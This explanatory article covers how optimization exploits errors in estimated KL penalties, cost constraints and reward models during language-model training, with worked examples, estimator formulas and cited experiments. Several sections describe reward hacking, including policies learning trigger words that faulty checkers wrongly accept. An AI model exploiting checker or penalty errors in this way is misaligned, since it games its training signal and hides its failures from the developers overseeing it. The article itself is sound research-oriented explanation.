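# How optimization exploits errors in estimated penalties and constraints

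## What is an estimated penalty or constraint, and how can the estimate be wrong?

Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward function, which assigns a number to the outcome of each action. The system's policy is the rule that assigns probabilities to its possible actions. The goal is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A language model is a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

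Developers often train language models on a reward that is itself learned. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model then trains to score well on the reward model. Too much of this training ruins the output. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists repeated text, switches of language, and readable mathematical reasoning with badly wrong answers among the results. Developers therefore add a safeguard term, a penalty or constraint meant to rule out such solutions. They can rarely compute this term exactly, so the optimizer uses an estimate of it from a formula or another learned model.

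### Penalties and constraints

With a penalty, the objective is

maximize E[reward] − β × penalty

where E means the average over the policy's own outputs and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. In most RLHF implementations as of 2026, according to Lambert, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the one from which training began. Its main purpose, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain it, is to limit the damage from reward-model errors, by keeping the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's errors are small. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, mention language drift and the forgetting of earlier skills as further reasons for it.

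KL divergence averages, over the policy's outputs y, the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each output than the reference does:

KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × log [policy(y) / reference(y)]

Suppose a model has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives each half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The divergence KL(policy ‖ reference) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It would be zero if the two models were identical. Swapping them gives 0.51, because the average is then taken over the reference's answers. Most of the RLHF literature calls KL(policy ‖ reference) "reverse KL" and KL(reference ‖ policy) "forward KL", but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) uses "reverse" for the second formula,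 so the formula is a safer guide than the name.

If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the best policy without a penalty always answers A. With an exact KL penalty and β = 0.5, the best policy answers A about 88% of the time. (The general solution multiplies each reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.) The policy can still move toward higher reward, but the penalty grows as it moves further from the reference.

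A constraint works differently, by setting a limit:

maximize E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

Here the cost function measures something unwanted, and d is the highest average amount the designer will accept. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives entry into an unsafe state and a measure of damage as typical costs. Under a fixed β, a large enough reward can outweigh any finite amount of drift, but no reward can make a policy acceptable if its expected cost is above d.

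The two forms are closely related in practice, because a common way to solve the constrained problem is to use a penalty. The policy is trained on the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises during training when the measured cost is above the limit d and falls when it is below. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. An estimated cost therefore affects both the score of each action and the value of λ. If the estimate is too low, λ can keep falling while the true cost is over the limit.

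Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this scheme to language models. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model gives harmful responses positive scores and harmless ones negative scores. The researchers first required every response to score zero or below, but that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average score instead. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a limit on expected cost is weaker than one that must hold at every step, since a low average can include a few very bad cases. Measuring cost perfectly would not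 remove this weakness, because it comes from the choice of constraint. A penalty and a constraint can also be used together. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes the Safe RLHF problem as reward minus β times KL, subject to a cap on expected cost.

### Why exact values are out of reach

For a real language model, unlike the two-answer model, the KL sum runs over every possible string. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this set is infinite. Even if every response had exactly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum would have 10^500 terms. A developer can instead estimate KL by drawing some responses from the policy, looking up the probability that each model assigns to them, and averaging the log-ratios. Each log-ratio is exact, so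 the estimate can be wrong only because it uses a sample of responses instead of the full sum.

Diffusion language models lack even the individual terms. Such a model starts from masked text and fills in the blanks over several steps, so it can reach the same finished text in many ways, and the text's probability is the sum over all of them. *SPG* (Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual substitute, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that is never larger than the true log-likelihood.

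In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the task as answering "what if" questions, such as what would have happened if the doctor had given a different dose. If nobody observed the outcome, more computation cannot recover it. A standard safeguard, called pessimism, lowers the estimated value of actions where data are scarce, but the size of this penalty depends on an estimate of how uncertain the value is.

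Safety costs can have the same problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) covers the case where nobody has specified the cost function or the threshold, so training has to infer both. The learned constraint should be equivalent to the true one, but this is hard to check because the true one is unknown.

### Bias, variance and the estimation gap

Statisticians describe an estimator's errors by its bias and variance. Bias is the average estimate minus the true value, and variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. Schulman (2020) writes in *Approximating KL Divergence* that a good estimator has no bias and low variance.

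Schulman's test shows that an estimator with no bias can still have high variance. He compared two normal distributions whose means were a tenth of a standard deviation apart, with a true KL of 0.005. The log-ratio of a single sample (the estimator k1) had no bias, but its standard deviation was 20 times the true value. Half the squared log-ratio (k2) reduced the standard deviation to 1.42 times the true value, with a bias of only 0.2%. When he moved the distributions further apart, to a true KL of 0.5, k2's bias grew to 25%. An estimator that is nearly unbiased at the start of training, when the policy is close to the reference, may therefore become substantially biased as training moves the policy away.

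The direction of a safeguard's error matters as much as its size. The estimation gap is the true penalty minus the estimated one, so a positive gap means that the safeguard understates the problem. In the two-answer example, if an estimator returned 0.20 instead of 0.37, the gap would be 0.17, and with β = 0.5 the policy's objective would be about 0.08 too high. The same subtraction works for costs. If the limit is 0.10, the true expected cost is 0.13 and the estimate is 0.08, the policy passes the constraint check even though it exceeds the limit.

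For any one policy, the average gap is the bias with its sign reversed. Bias alone does not indicate whether training widens the gap. Exploitation occurs when optimization widens the gap because a wider gap raises the objective, which does not happen with many estimation errors.

### Five ways for the estimate to go wrong

The mildest error is random noise that is new at every training step, because it averages out. Suppose a developer estimates the KL of the 90/10 policy from one sampled answer at a time. An A gives an estimate of +0.59 and a B gives −1.61. Neither is close to the true KL of 0.37, and one estimate in ten is negative, although a true KL never is. Averaging more samples reduces the standard deviation from 0.66 with one sample to 0.07 with a hundred. The noise can still make training erratic. Amini and colleagues built an estimator with the same average as the plain one and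 provably no more variance, and found less instability from one RLHF run to the next.

A learned model makes persistent errors, which stay the same each time the same output or action comes up. If a cost model scores a dangerous set of instructions as harmless because it is written as a poem, it will make the same mistake every time, and averaging over more samples won't correct it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can partly correct such errors, because the policy can try an overrated action and the disappointing result then lowers the estimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) explains that errors remain in offline learning because no new data arrive to correct them, and that they spread because the method computes the value of each action partly from the estimated values of the actions that follow.

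An estimate can also have the right value but the wrong gradient. The gradient shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the objective, and training uses only the gradient to update the parameters. Tang and Munos found open-source projects that compute an unbiased KL estimate and then differentiate it. In the two-answer example, let p be the policy's probability of A, now at 0.9. The true KL rises at a rate of 2.2 as p increases, so the penalty should push p back down. Differentiating the sampled log-ratio gives 1.11 when the sample is A and −10 when it is B, and the weighted average of these is zero. The penalty's logged value is therefore correct on average, but the penalty doesn't push p down on average. This happens because changing p alters both the log-ratios and how often each answer is sampled, and the differentiation misses the change in frequency.

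Some estimators bound the true value from only one side. The ELBO is a lower bound on the true log-likelihood, so raising it guarantees that the true value is at least that high, but lowering it doesn't guarantee that the true value falls. If a bad response has a true log-likelihood of −10 and an ELBO of −12, training can push the ELBO down to −20 without changing the true log-likelihood. Wang and colleagues identify this as a flaw in earlier methods for diffusion language models, and use an upper bound for the responses that training should make less likely. A similar mistake can affect a KL penalty. If the ELBO replaces the policy's log-likelihood while the reference term stays exact, the estimated penalty can be too small but never too large.

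Finally, the samples may not come from the distribution the formula requires. According to the documentation for *k3_kl_token_estimate*, a function in the machine-learning library PyTorch, the estimate is unbiased only if the scored tokens are samples from the distribution in question. Training often breaks this condition by being off-policy, which means the model learns from responses that an older copy of it produced. Say the policy is now 90/10 but the stored answers date from when it was 50/50. The average log-ratio over those answers is −0.51, while the true KL is +0.37. Schulman's third formula, k3, which cannot go negative, gives 1.27 on the same answers, which matches neither direction of the divergence. A larger batch would make these estimates less noisy but would not correct them.

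These errors can occur together. A developer might score stale samples with a learned cost model and differentiate the result incorrectly. Telling the errors apart is still useful because they have different remedies. For example, taking more samples reduces fresh noise but doesn't correct the other errors.

### Errors in the reward

A mistake in the safeguard is easy to confuse with a mistake in the reward, partly because the safeguard often exists to contain reward mistakes. Kwa and colleagues write the training reward as U = V + X, where V is the true usefulness of an output and X is the reward model's error. They then ask whether a KL penalty keeps X under control. Throughout the mathematics they assume the KL is exact, so the estimation gap is zero.

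Their answer depends on how often extreme values of X occur. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but not vanishingly so, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and a KL from the reference arbitrarily close to zero, yet are no more truly useful than the model that training started from. Such a policy can be built by choosing a very high threshold t and making outputs with an error above t appear a fraction c/t of the time, for some constant c. The average reward rises by about c however high the threshold is, while the KL shrinks toward zero as t grows because the policy differs from the reference so rarely. If the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, the penalty works, and gradually loosening it lets true usefulness grow without limit (assuming that usefulness itself is light-tailed and has no upper bound).

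The two open reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed. In one calculation, they assumed that 1% of a policy's outputs were the highest-scoring text that an automated search had found. This would add about 13 nats of KL but raise the reward by less than 0.03. The theorem therefore describes more a possible failure than a common one at present. It does show that reward hacking can occur despite a KL penalty whose value is known exactly, so a developer who sees a high reward, a low KL and bad outputs cannot conclude from these that the KL estimate is wrong.

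The safeguard term, rather than the reward, can also cause training to collapse. Shah and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with a reward that checks the final answer against the known solution, so the reward needed no learned model of human preferences. For each model, they kept the task the same and varied the safeguard's KL formula, its place in the training objective and its weight β. Depending on these choices, some runs were stable and others collapsed.

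A learned cost model is harder to distinguish from a reward model, because developers build both in much the same way, from human comparisons, and both can fail for the same reasons. But the policy is trained to maximize the reward while keeping the cost within a limit, so an error in the reward gives it a false target, and an error in the cost allows behavior the limit was meant to prevent.

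## Why would an optimizer move toward the estimator's errors?

When training uses an estimated penalty, its objective splits into two parts:

reward − β × estimated penalty = (reward − β × true penalty) + β × estimation gap

The part in brackets is what the developer wants to maximize. The rest is a bonus for any policy whose penalty the estimator understates. The optimizer maximizes only the total, so understating the penalty by more raises the total as much as an equal reduction in the true penalty. This can happen without the optimizer having any information about where the estimator is wrong. How much the bonus matters depends on how the errors vary across policies and how many policies the optimizer can reach.

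### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several alternatives and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the estimate of the chosen alternative is too high on average. If all the alternatives are worth zero and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three alternatives and 1.54 with ten.

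*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that also works for penalties. For penalties, the proof compares the chosen candidate, which has the lowest estimated penalty, with the candidate that has the lowest true penalty. The chosen candidate's estimate is no higher than the other's and its true penalty is no lower, so its estimation gap (true penalty minus estimate) is at least as large. The other candidate's gap averages zero because its estimate is unbiased and wasn't used to identify it. The chosen candidate's gap must therefore average zero or more.

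Suppose every candidate has a true penalty of 10, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of 100 estimates will be about 5.0 on average, but the candidate it belongs to still has a true penalty of 10.

| Candidates | Lowest estimate if all true penalties are 10 | Lowest estimate if true penalties vary | True penalty of that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
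| 10 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.4 |

When the true penalties vary, choosing the candidate with the lowest estimate tends to find a better-than-average candidate, but its estimate is too low. Among 100 candidates with an average true penalty of 10, the one with the lowest estimate has a true penalty of about 6.5 and an estimated penalty of 2.9. With exact penalties, the optimizer would have found a candidate at about 5.0. The estimation error therefore raises the chosen candidate's true penalty by about 1.5 and makes its reported penalty about 3.5 too low.

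Larger real differences between the candidates weaken the effect. Smith and Winkler tried three alternatives whose true values were evenly spaced. When the spacing was one standard deviation of the error, the best alternative had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54 standard deviations. When the spacing was two standard deviations, the figures were 92% and 0.21. The original article printed 0.22 instead of 0.54, which Smith and Winkler (2007) traced to a mistake in their simulation.

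Their Bayesian remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, giving less weight to noisier estimates. In the example with varying penalties, the true penalties and the errors vary equally, so the corrected value lies halfway between the estimate and the average of 10. An estimate of 2.9 becomes about 6.5, which is right on average. The correction can change which candidate wins only if some estimates are noisier than others. Say one candidate has an estimate of 4 with an error of standard deviation 1, and another has an estimate of 3 with an error of standard deviation 4. The second has the lower raw estimate, but after correction the first is lower, at 5.2 compared with 8.6. An optimizer that uses raw estimates thus tends to favor candidates for which the estimator is least reliable. Ben-Haim points out that the probabilities needed for the correction are hard to know.

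### Two forms of Goodhart's law

The same problem appears in discussions of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. Two of them need only selection on an imperfect measure. (The others involve an intervention that changes what causes the measure, or another agent with different goals.)

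In the regressional form, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for high noise. The example with varying penalties has this form. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

The extremal form occurs when selection leads to unusual cases, where the measure relates differently to the goal. This can happen because the measure is a simplified model that fits only the ordinary range, just as a straight line may fit a curve well over a short interval and badly outside it. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so a limit on measured wind speed would fail in the worst storms.

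*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional form to interpolation and the extremal form to extrapolation. It describes the regressional form as easier to beat, because Bayesian correction handles it. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because data from ordinary cases may not show how the estimator's error changes in extreme ones. For example, a safety-cost model trained on ordinary responses could have a small, well-measured error on those responses but an unknown error on the strange responses that a heavily trained policy produces.

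Larger errors outside the familiar range do not always favor the optimizer, though. Schulman's estimator k2, for example, becomes too high as the policy moves away from the reference, which discourages further drift and makes training too cautious. An optimizer can exploit a penalty only where the estimate is too low, and some standard modeling choices produce such errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) point out that regularization, which keeps a model from overfitting, pushes its estimates toward zero where data are scarce. If the model estimates harm, unfamiliar actions would then look safe.

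Bastani and colleagues studied estimated benefits by simulating the assignment of refugees to cities, in a setting where no assignment could raise employment above what random placement achieves. A common method, which fits a model to past placements and uses it both to choose and to evaluate new ones, estimated gains of about 60%. They also prove that the false gains can remain even when the model is accurate on past data and the new placements are evaluated on a separate sample. Splitting the data removes the effect of chance errors in one sample, but two models with the same built-in bias will still produce the same wrong answer.

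### Fresh and persistent errors during training

Unlike a single choice among candidates, training consists of many small steps. Among the 100 candidates whose true penalties are all 10, the lowest estimate is 5.0. If the error is redrawn each time that candidate is scored, its next estimate will be 10 on average, and its advantage disappears at the next step. If the error persists, the estimate is 5.0 every time, so training keeps making that candidate more probable.

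Persistent errors matter more relative to random noise as training gets longer. Suppose fresh noise moves a parameter by 0.1 in a random direction at each step, while a persistent error moves it by 0.01 in the same direction every time. Random movements partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After 100 steps, each source has moved the parameter by about 1. After 10,000 steps, the noise has moved it by about 10 and the persistent error by 100, if nothing else pulls it back.

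If a developer reuses the same samples, the optimizer encounters the same sampling errors at every step and can fit them. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to explain the resulting bias, and links it to overfitting in machine learning. On average, the lowest cost that an optimizer can find on a sample is no higher than the lowest true cost. A larger sample makes the typical error smaller, but according to *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023), the probability of an over-optimistic result does not go to zero. Selecting a checkpoint creates a similar problem. If a developer saves 100 versions of a policy and releases the one with the lowest measured KL, that measurement is probably too low, which measuring KL again on a new sample would reveal.

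The best evidence on the two kinds of error in language-model training comes from studies of rewards rather than safeguards. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automated checkers, the programs and models that decide whether an answer is correct. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the reward on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers reversed the reward on 30% of them. The reversals applied to whole questions, so no particular style of answer could trigger them.

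Errors that the policy can trigger are much more harmful. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments with deliberately faulty checkers. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python". When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because answers that used it had too small an advantage over honest ones. The checker's overall error rate was a poor predictor of the loss, which depended on this advantage and on how often the model produced the trigger before training.

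Training can therefore exploit a persistent error only if the error also depends on something the policy controls and the policy produces the favorable cases often enough to learn from them.

### Correlated errors, heavy tails and larger searches

The worked example assumed independent errors. The curse is weaker if the candidates' errors are positively correlated, because an error that affects every candidate equally doesn't change which one is chosen. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, whose estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The chosen one is overestimated 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the average bias is zero. In the penalty example, a correlation of 0.75 between the candidates' errors would halve the gap for the best of 100,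 from 5.0 to 2.5.

A learned model usually makes similar errors on similar outputs. This gives an optimizer fewer independent chances to find a large error, but it can also make a large error easier to reach. If the estimated penalty falls gradually toward a region where the model underestimates it, gradient training can follow the slope there, whereas it would find an isolated error only by luck.

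It also matters whether the errors are related to the truth. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for the case where both follow a normal distribution. When selection moves the estimate far from its average, the truth moves by this fraction of the distance:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the truth, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance. In the example with varying penalties, a and b are both 4 and c is 0, so the fraction is one half. If the error instead has a variance of 16 and a covariance of −6 with the true penalty, worse candidates tend to receive more favorable errors. The estimates have the same spread as before, and the best of 100 still has an estimate of 2.9. But the fraction is now −0.25, and that candidate's true penalty is about 11.8, which is worse than a random choice. Someone who saw only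 the estimates could not tell the two cases apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result assumes that the truth varies more than the error, which rules out this reversal.

The normal distribution also makes very large errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that for one candidate in 1,000 the estimator fails and returns the lowest possible value, whatever the true penalty. A search over 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including such a case, and the winner's true penalty is about 6.8 on average. A search over 10,000 almost certainly includes one, and the winner's true penalty is back to 10, compared with about 4.6 without the failures. The larger search therefore loses the benefit of the smaller one, and a test on 100 candidates would usually miss the problem.

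Kwa and colleagues prove a general result of this type for rewards, without any KL penalty. They select outputs whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true usefulness and has a sufficiently heavier tail than usefulness does, then raising the threshold eventually returns the usefulness of the selected outputs to the average of all outputs. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls a Goodhart effect weak when excessive optimization is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case, in which large errors tend to accompany low true value and further selection drives the true value toward its minimum.

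### Why constraints fail at the boundary

With a constraint, a small error can decide whether the optimizer accepts a solution. If the penalty in the earlier example with varying penalties is instead used as a constraint with a limit of 7, candidates with an estimated penalty of exactly 7 have a true penalty of 8.5 on average, and 86% of them exceed the limit. Among candidates with an estimate of 3, 36% exceed it. Barely acceptable estimates are so unreliable here because many more candidates have true penalties near 10 than near 4, so most candidates with an estimate of 7 have a penalty that the estimator understated. With a looser limit of 13, only 14% of candidates with an estimate of exactly 13 would exceed the limit.

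The reward often makes this worse. If riskier solutions earn more reward, the optimizer favors the riskiest one that passes the check. A solution with a true cost of 9 and an estimate of 7 passes, and it may earn more than one whose true cost is 7. A solution with a true cost of 6 and an estimate of 8 fails. The optimizer therefore picks the highest-reward solution from a set that includes bad solutions with understated costs and excludes good ones with overstated costs.

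Lam and Qian (2019) note in *Combating Conservativeness in Data-Driven Optimization under Uncertainty* that if the best solution lies on the boundary, replacing the true constraint with a sample average gives an unacceptable solution with significant probability. The problem may not arise if the best solution lies well inside the boundary, but nobody knows in advance whether it does. They conclude that the estimated constraint needs a safety margin.

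An ordinary safety margin can barely reduce constraint violations. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested one in simulations of a chemical reactor, a chemical plant and a water network, where a learned model replaced one constraint in each, such as the minimum pressure in the water network. The margin was large enough to cover the model's error on about 90% of random inputs. Adding it lowered the rate at which the optimizer's solutions broke the true constraint from 48.8% to 48.5% in the reactor, from 36.6% to 35.2% in the plant, and from 50.7% to 48.5% in the water network.

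In a further experiment on the reactor and the plant, the margin covered as few as 17% of the optimizer's solutions in some runs. To check whether the model was simply worse near the boundary, Thind and colleagues tested random points equally close to it. In almost every run, the margin covered these points better, by 12 to 70 percentage points, so the optimizer was finding the parts of the boundary where the model was worst. When they changed the objective to pull solutions away from the boundary, coverage rose to 100% in 28 of 30 runs.

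They also constructed a simple case in which a correct margin is useless. A solution consists of two numbers, u and v, each between 0 and 1, and the true constraint is u + v ≤ 1. The learned model ignores u and requires only v ≤ 1, so its error is exactly u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error at 90% of random points and tightens the learned constraint to v ≤ 0.1. An optimizer whose objective favors large values of both numbers will choose u = 1 and v = 0.1, which breaks the true constraint. If every objective is of this kind, the failure rate is 100%.

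A larger margin helps but worsens the objective. When Thind and colleagues aimed for 99% coverage of random inputs, one type of model became safe on the optimizer's solutions, but the objective was 20% to 26% worse. The margin for a neural network was still too small. Their method measures how often the optimizer's solutions break the constraint, and accepts a margin only if that rate is low enough. With a target rate of 12%, they retested 22 accepted margins on new objectives, and none had a violation rate above 5%.

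The margin needed for a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad event, depends on how many solutions the optimizer can try. Suppose the limit is 5% and a developer estimates each solution's probability from 1,000 samples. A solution with a true probability of 6% passes about 10% of the time. If the optimizer can try 50 such solutions, each with its own samples, at least one will almost certainly pass. One remedy, which *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) credits to Luedtke and Ahmed, is to enforce a stricter limit than the one wanted. With a 4% limit, each of the 6% solutions passes only about 0.3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the 50 passes is still about 15%.

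The margin must therefore grow with the number of alternatives. Lam and Qian cite a result that it grows in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of adjustable quantities and n is the number of samples. For a model with billions of parameters, such a margin would probably exclude every useful policy. Lam and Qian propose checking only the much smaller set of solutions that the optimizer would return under different safety margins.

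An unbiased estimate is also the wrong aim for a safeguard that must rarely underestimate a cost. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) shows that the estimator must be pessimistic and overstate the cost on purpose if the probability of underestimating it is to fall exponentially as data accumulate.

### Three marks of exploitation

A safeguard's failure counts as exploitation only when the estimation gap is positive, the gap grows with optimization pressure, and this growth improves the training objective. Optimization pressure here means anything that lets the optimizer search harder, such as more training steps, more candidates or a smaller β.

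The two-answer model from earlier shows all three on a small scale. Suppose the estimator always returns half the true KL, with β = 0.5. The gap between the true and estimated KL is zero at the start, when the policy matches the reference. With an exact penalty, training would stop when the policy gave the rewarded answer 88% of the time. The gap there is 0.16, and moving on to 98% raises the training objective from 0.80 to 0.83. This move widens the gap to 0.30 and lowers the true objective from 0.72 to 0.68. The loss is small, and doubling β would eliminate it, but the policy moved because the estimator understated the penalty.

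An estimator that always returns 0.2 less than the true KL does not have this effect, because the gap is the same for every policy and so cannot influence the choice between them. In a constraint, the same error would loosen the limit by 0.2. The policy would settle in the wrong place, but more training wouldn't widen the gap. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar case with rewards, in which weak software tests accepted some incorrect programs. The errors raised the training reward by 8.4 points and left accuracy on other tests almost unchanged, but the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps.

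Training can also optimize the wrong objective even when the estimated KL matches the true KL. With the gradient error that Tang and Munos found, the policy in the two-answer model would end up always giving the rewarded answer, and the log would correctly show a KL of 0.69.

In plain instability, by contrast, noise makes the estimated penalty too high at some steps and too low at others, so its error keeps changing sign. If the run then collapses and the reward falls without a matching drop in the estimated penalty, the training objective falls too, and the optimizer has gained nothing from the error.

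## Does an unbiased KL estimate give the right training signal?

Developers estimate KL to monitor how far the policy has drifted, which requires the right value, and to limit that drift, which requires the right gradient. An unbiased estimate of the value can still give the wrong gradient. In the earlier two-answer example, the training signal from such an estimate averaged zero. The signal can also be that of a different divergence. Schulman compared three formulas for estimating KL's value and noted that KL in reinforcement learning is often only a diagnostic. Developers later put the same formulas into the training objective.

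### Three formulas for one quantity

Each formula needs one response y drawn from the policy and the ratio r = reference(y) / policy(y), which is above 1 when the reference makes the response more probable than the policy does:

- k1 = −log r
- k2 = ½ (log r)²
- k3 = (r − 1) − log r

As Schulman's test showed, k1 is unbiased but noisy, and k2 is less noisy but becomes biased as the two models move apart.

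Schulman got k3 by adding r − 1 to k1, which cancels some of k1's noise without changing its average. The average stays the same because r averages exactly 1 over the policy's responses, since policy(y) × r equals reference(y) and the reference probabilities sum to 1. k3 cannot be negative, because log r is never larger than r − 1. In Schulman's test with a true KL of 0.5, k3 had no bias and a standard deviation of 1.7 times the true value, compared with 2 times for k1, and he called it a strictly better estimator than k2. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, dispute this as a general claim, because k3 can have infinite variance when the two models differ greatly on rare responses.

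### The missing half of the gradient

The average of an estimate k is the sum of policy(y) × k(y) over all responses. A change in the model's parameters affects both factors, so the gradient has two terms:

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k × ∇log policy(y)]

Here ∇ is the gradient, or rate of change with respect to the parameters. The first term measures how the estimate changes for a response the policy has already drawn. The second accounts for changes in how often the policy draws each response. Automatic differentiation, the software that computes gradients, produces only the first term because it cannot differentiate through a random draw.

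Developers put the estimate in either the loss or the reward. If it is in the loss, they add it to the quantity that training minimizes and the software differentiates it, which supplies the first term. If it is in the reward, they subtract it from the reward as a plain number, and the reinforcement learning algorithm then makes responses with large deductions less likely, which supplies the second term. RLHF with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally has k1 in the reward. GRPO, an algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt and that DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, has k3 in the loss.

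The results for the loss follow from the fact that ∇log r = −∇log policy(y), since the reference does not change:

- **k1 in the loss** gives E[∇log policy(y)], which is always zero. The probabilities must keep summing to 1, so the increases and decreases cancel. The reference has dropped out of the expression, so this term cannot pull the policy toward it.
- **k2 in the loss** gives E[log(policy/reference) × ∇log policy(y)], which is exactly the gradient of KL(policy ‖ reference), although k2's value is biased.
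- **k3 in the loss** gives E[(1 − r) × ∇log policy(y)]. The 1 contributes nothing on average, and the rest is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy), the forward KL.

Using k1 in the reward gives the full correct gradient because the term this leaves out is zero. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient when the responses come from the current policy. With k3 in the reward, the expected gradient is that of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. Using k3 in both the reward and the loss gives the correct gradient, which is the sum of the two terms.

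Tang and Munos show that the penalty from k3 in the loss is a side effect of the r − 1 term, which Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant c leaves the average of the logged KL estimate unchanged but multiplies the average gradient by c. With c = 0 there is no penalty, with c = 2 the penalty is twice as strong, and with c = −1 it would push the policy away from the reference.

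The correction is simple. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) multiply k3 by the ratio of the policy's probability to a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio equals 1, so the value of k3 stays the same, but the ratio's derivative supplies the missing gradient term. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes a hybrid with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both directions of KL.

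### How the wrong gradient changes the result

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time. B gets a reward of 1, A gets 0, and the KL penalty is the KL multiplied by β = 0.5. Let q be the policy's probability of B. As q increases, the expected reward rises at a rate of 1, and the penalty rises half as fast as the KL, so training stops where the KL rises at a rate of 2.

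The reverse KL reaches that rate at q = 0.45. At that point the forward KL rises at only 1.42, so a policy trained with k3 in the loss continues to q = 0.59. The table gives the average outcome for each choice, leaving out sampling noise. The last column is the quantity the developer meant to maximize, the expected reward minus β times the true reverse KL.

| Estimate and place | Final probability of B | True reverse KL (nats) | Intended objective |
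|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| k3 in loss | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| k1 in loss | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |
| k3 in reward | 1.00 | 2.30 | −0.15 |

The untrained reference scores 0.10 on the intended objective, so the last two choices make the model worse than no training. Using k3 in the loss lowers the score only slightly, although the policy drifts about 75% further than intended.

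An estimator's accuracy does not predict where its gradient will take the policy. At the intended optimum, k2 averages 0.58, which is 42% too high, but training with its gradient still brings the policy to that optimum. k3 averages exactly the correct value there, 0.41, with less than a third of k1's standard deviation, but training with its gradient moves the policy past the optimum.

k3 in the reward fails because k3 is positive for any mismatch, including answers that the policy gives less often than the reference does. Once the policy gives B 80% of the time, the deduction is 1.2 for B and 2.0 for A. The penalty then discourages A, the reference's usual answer, and drives the policy further away.

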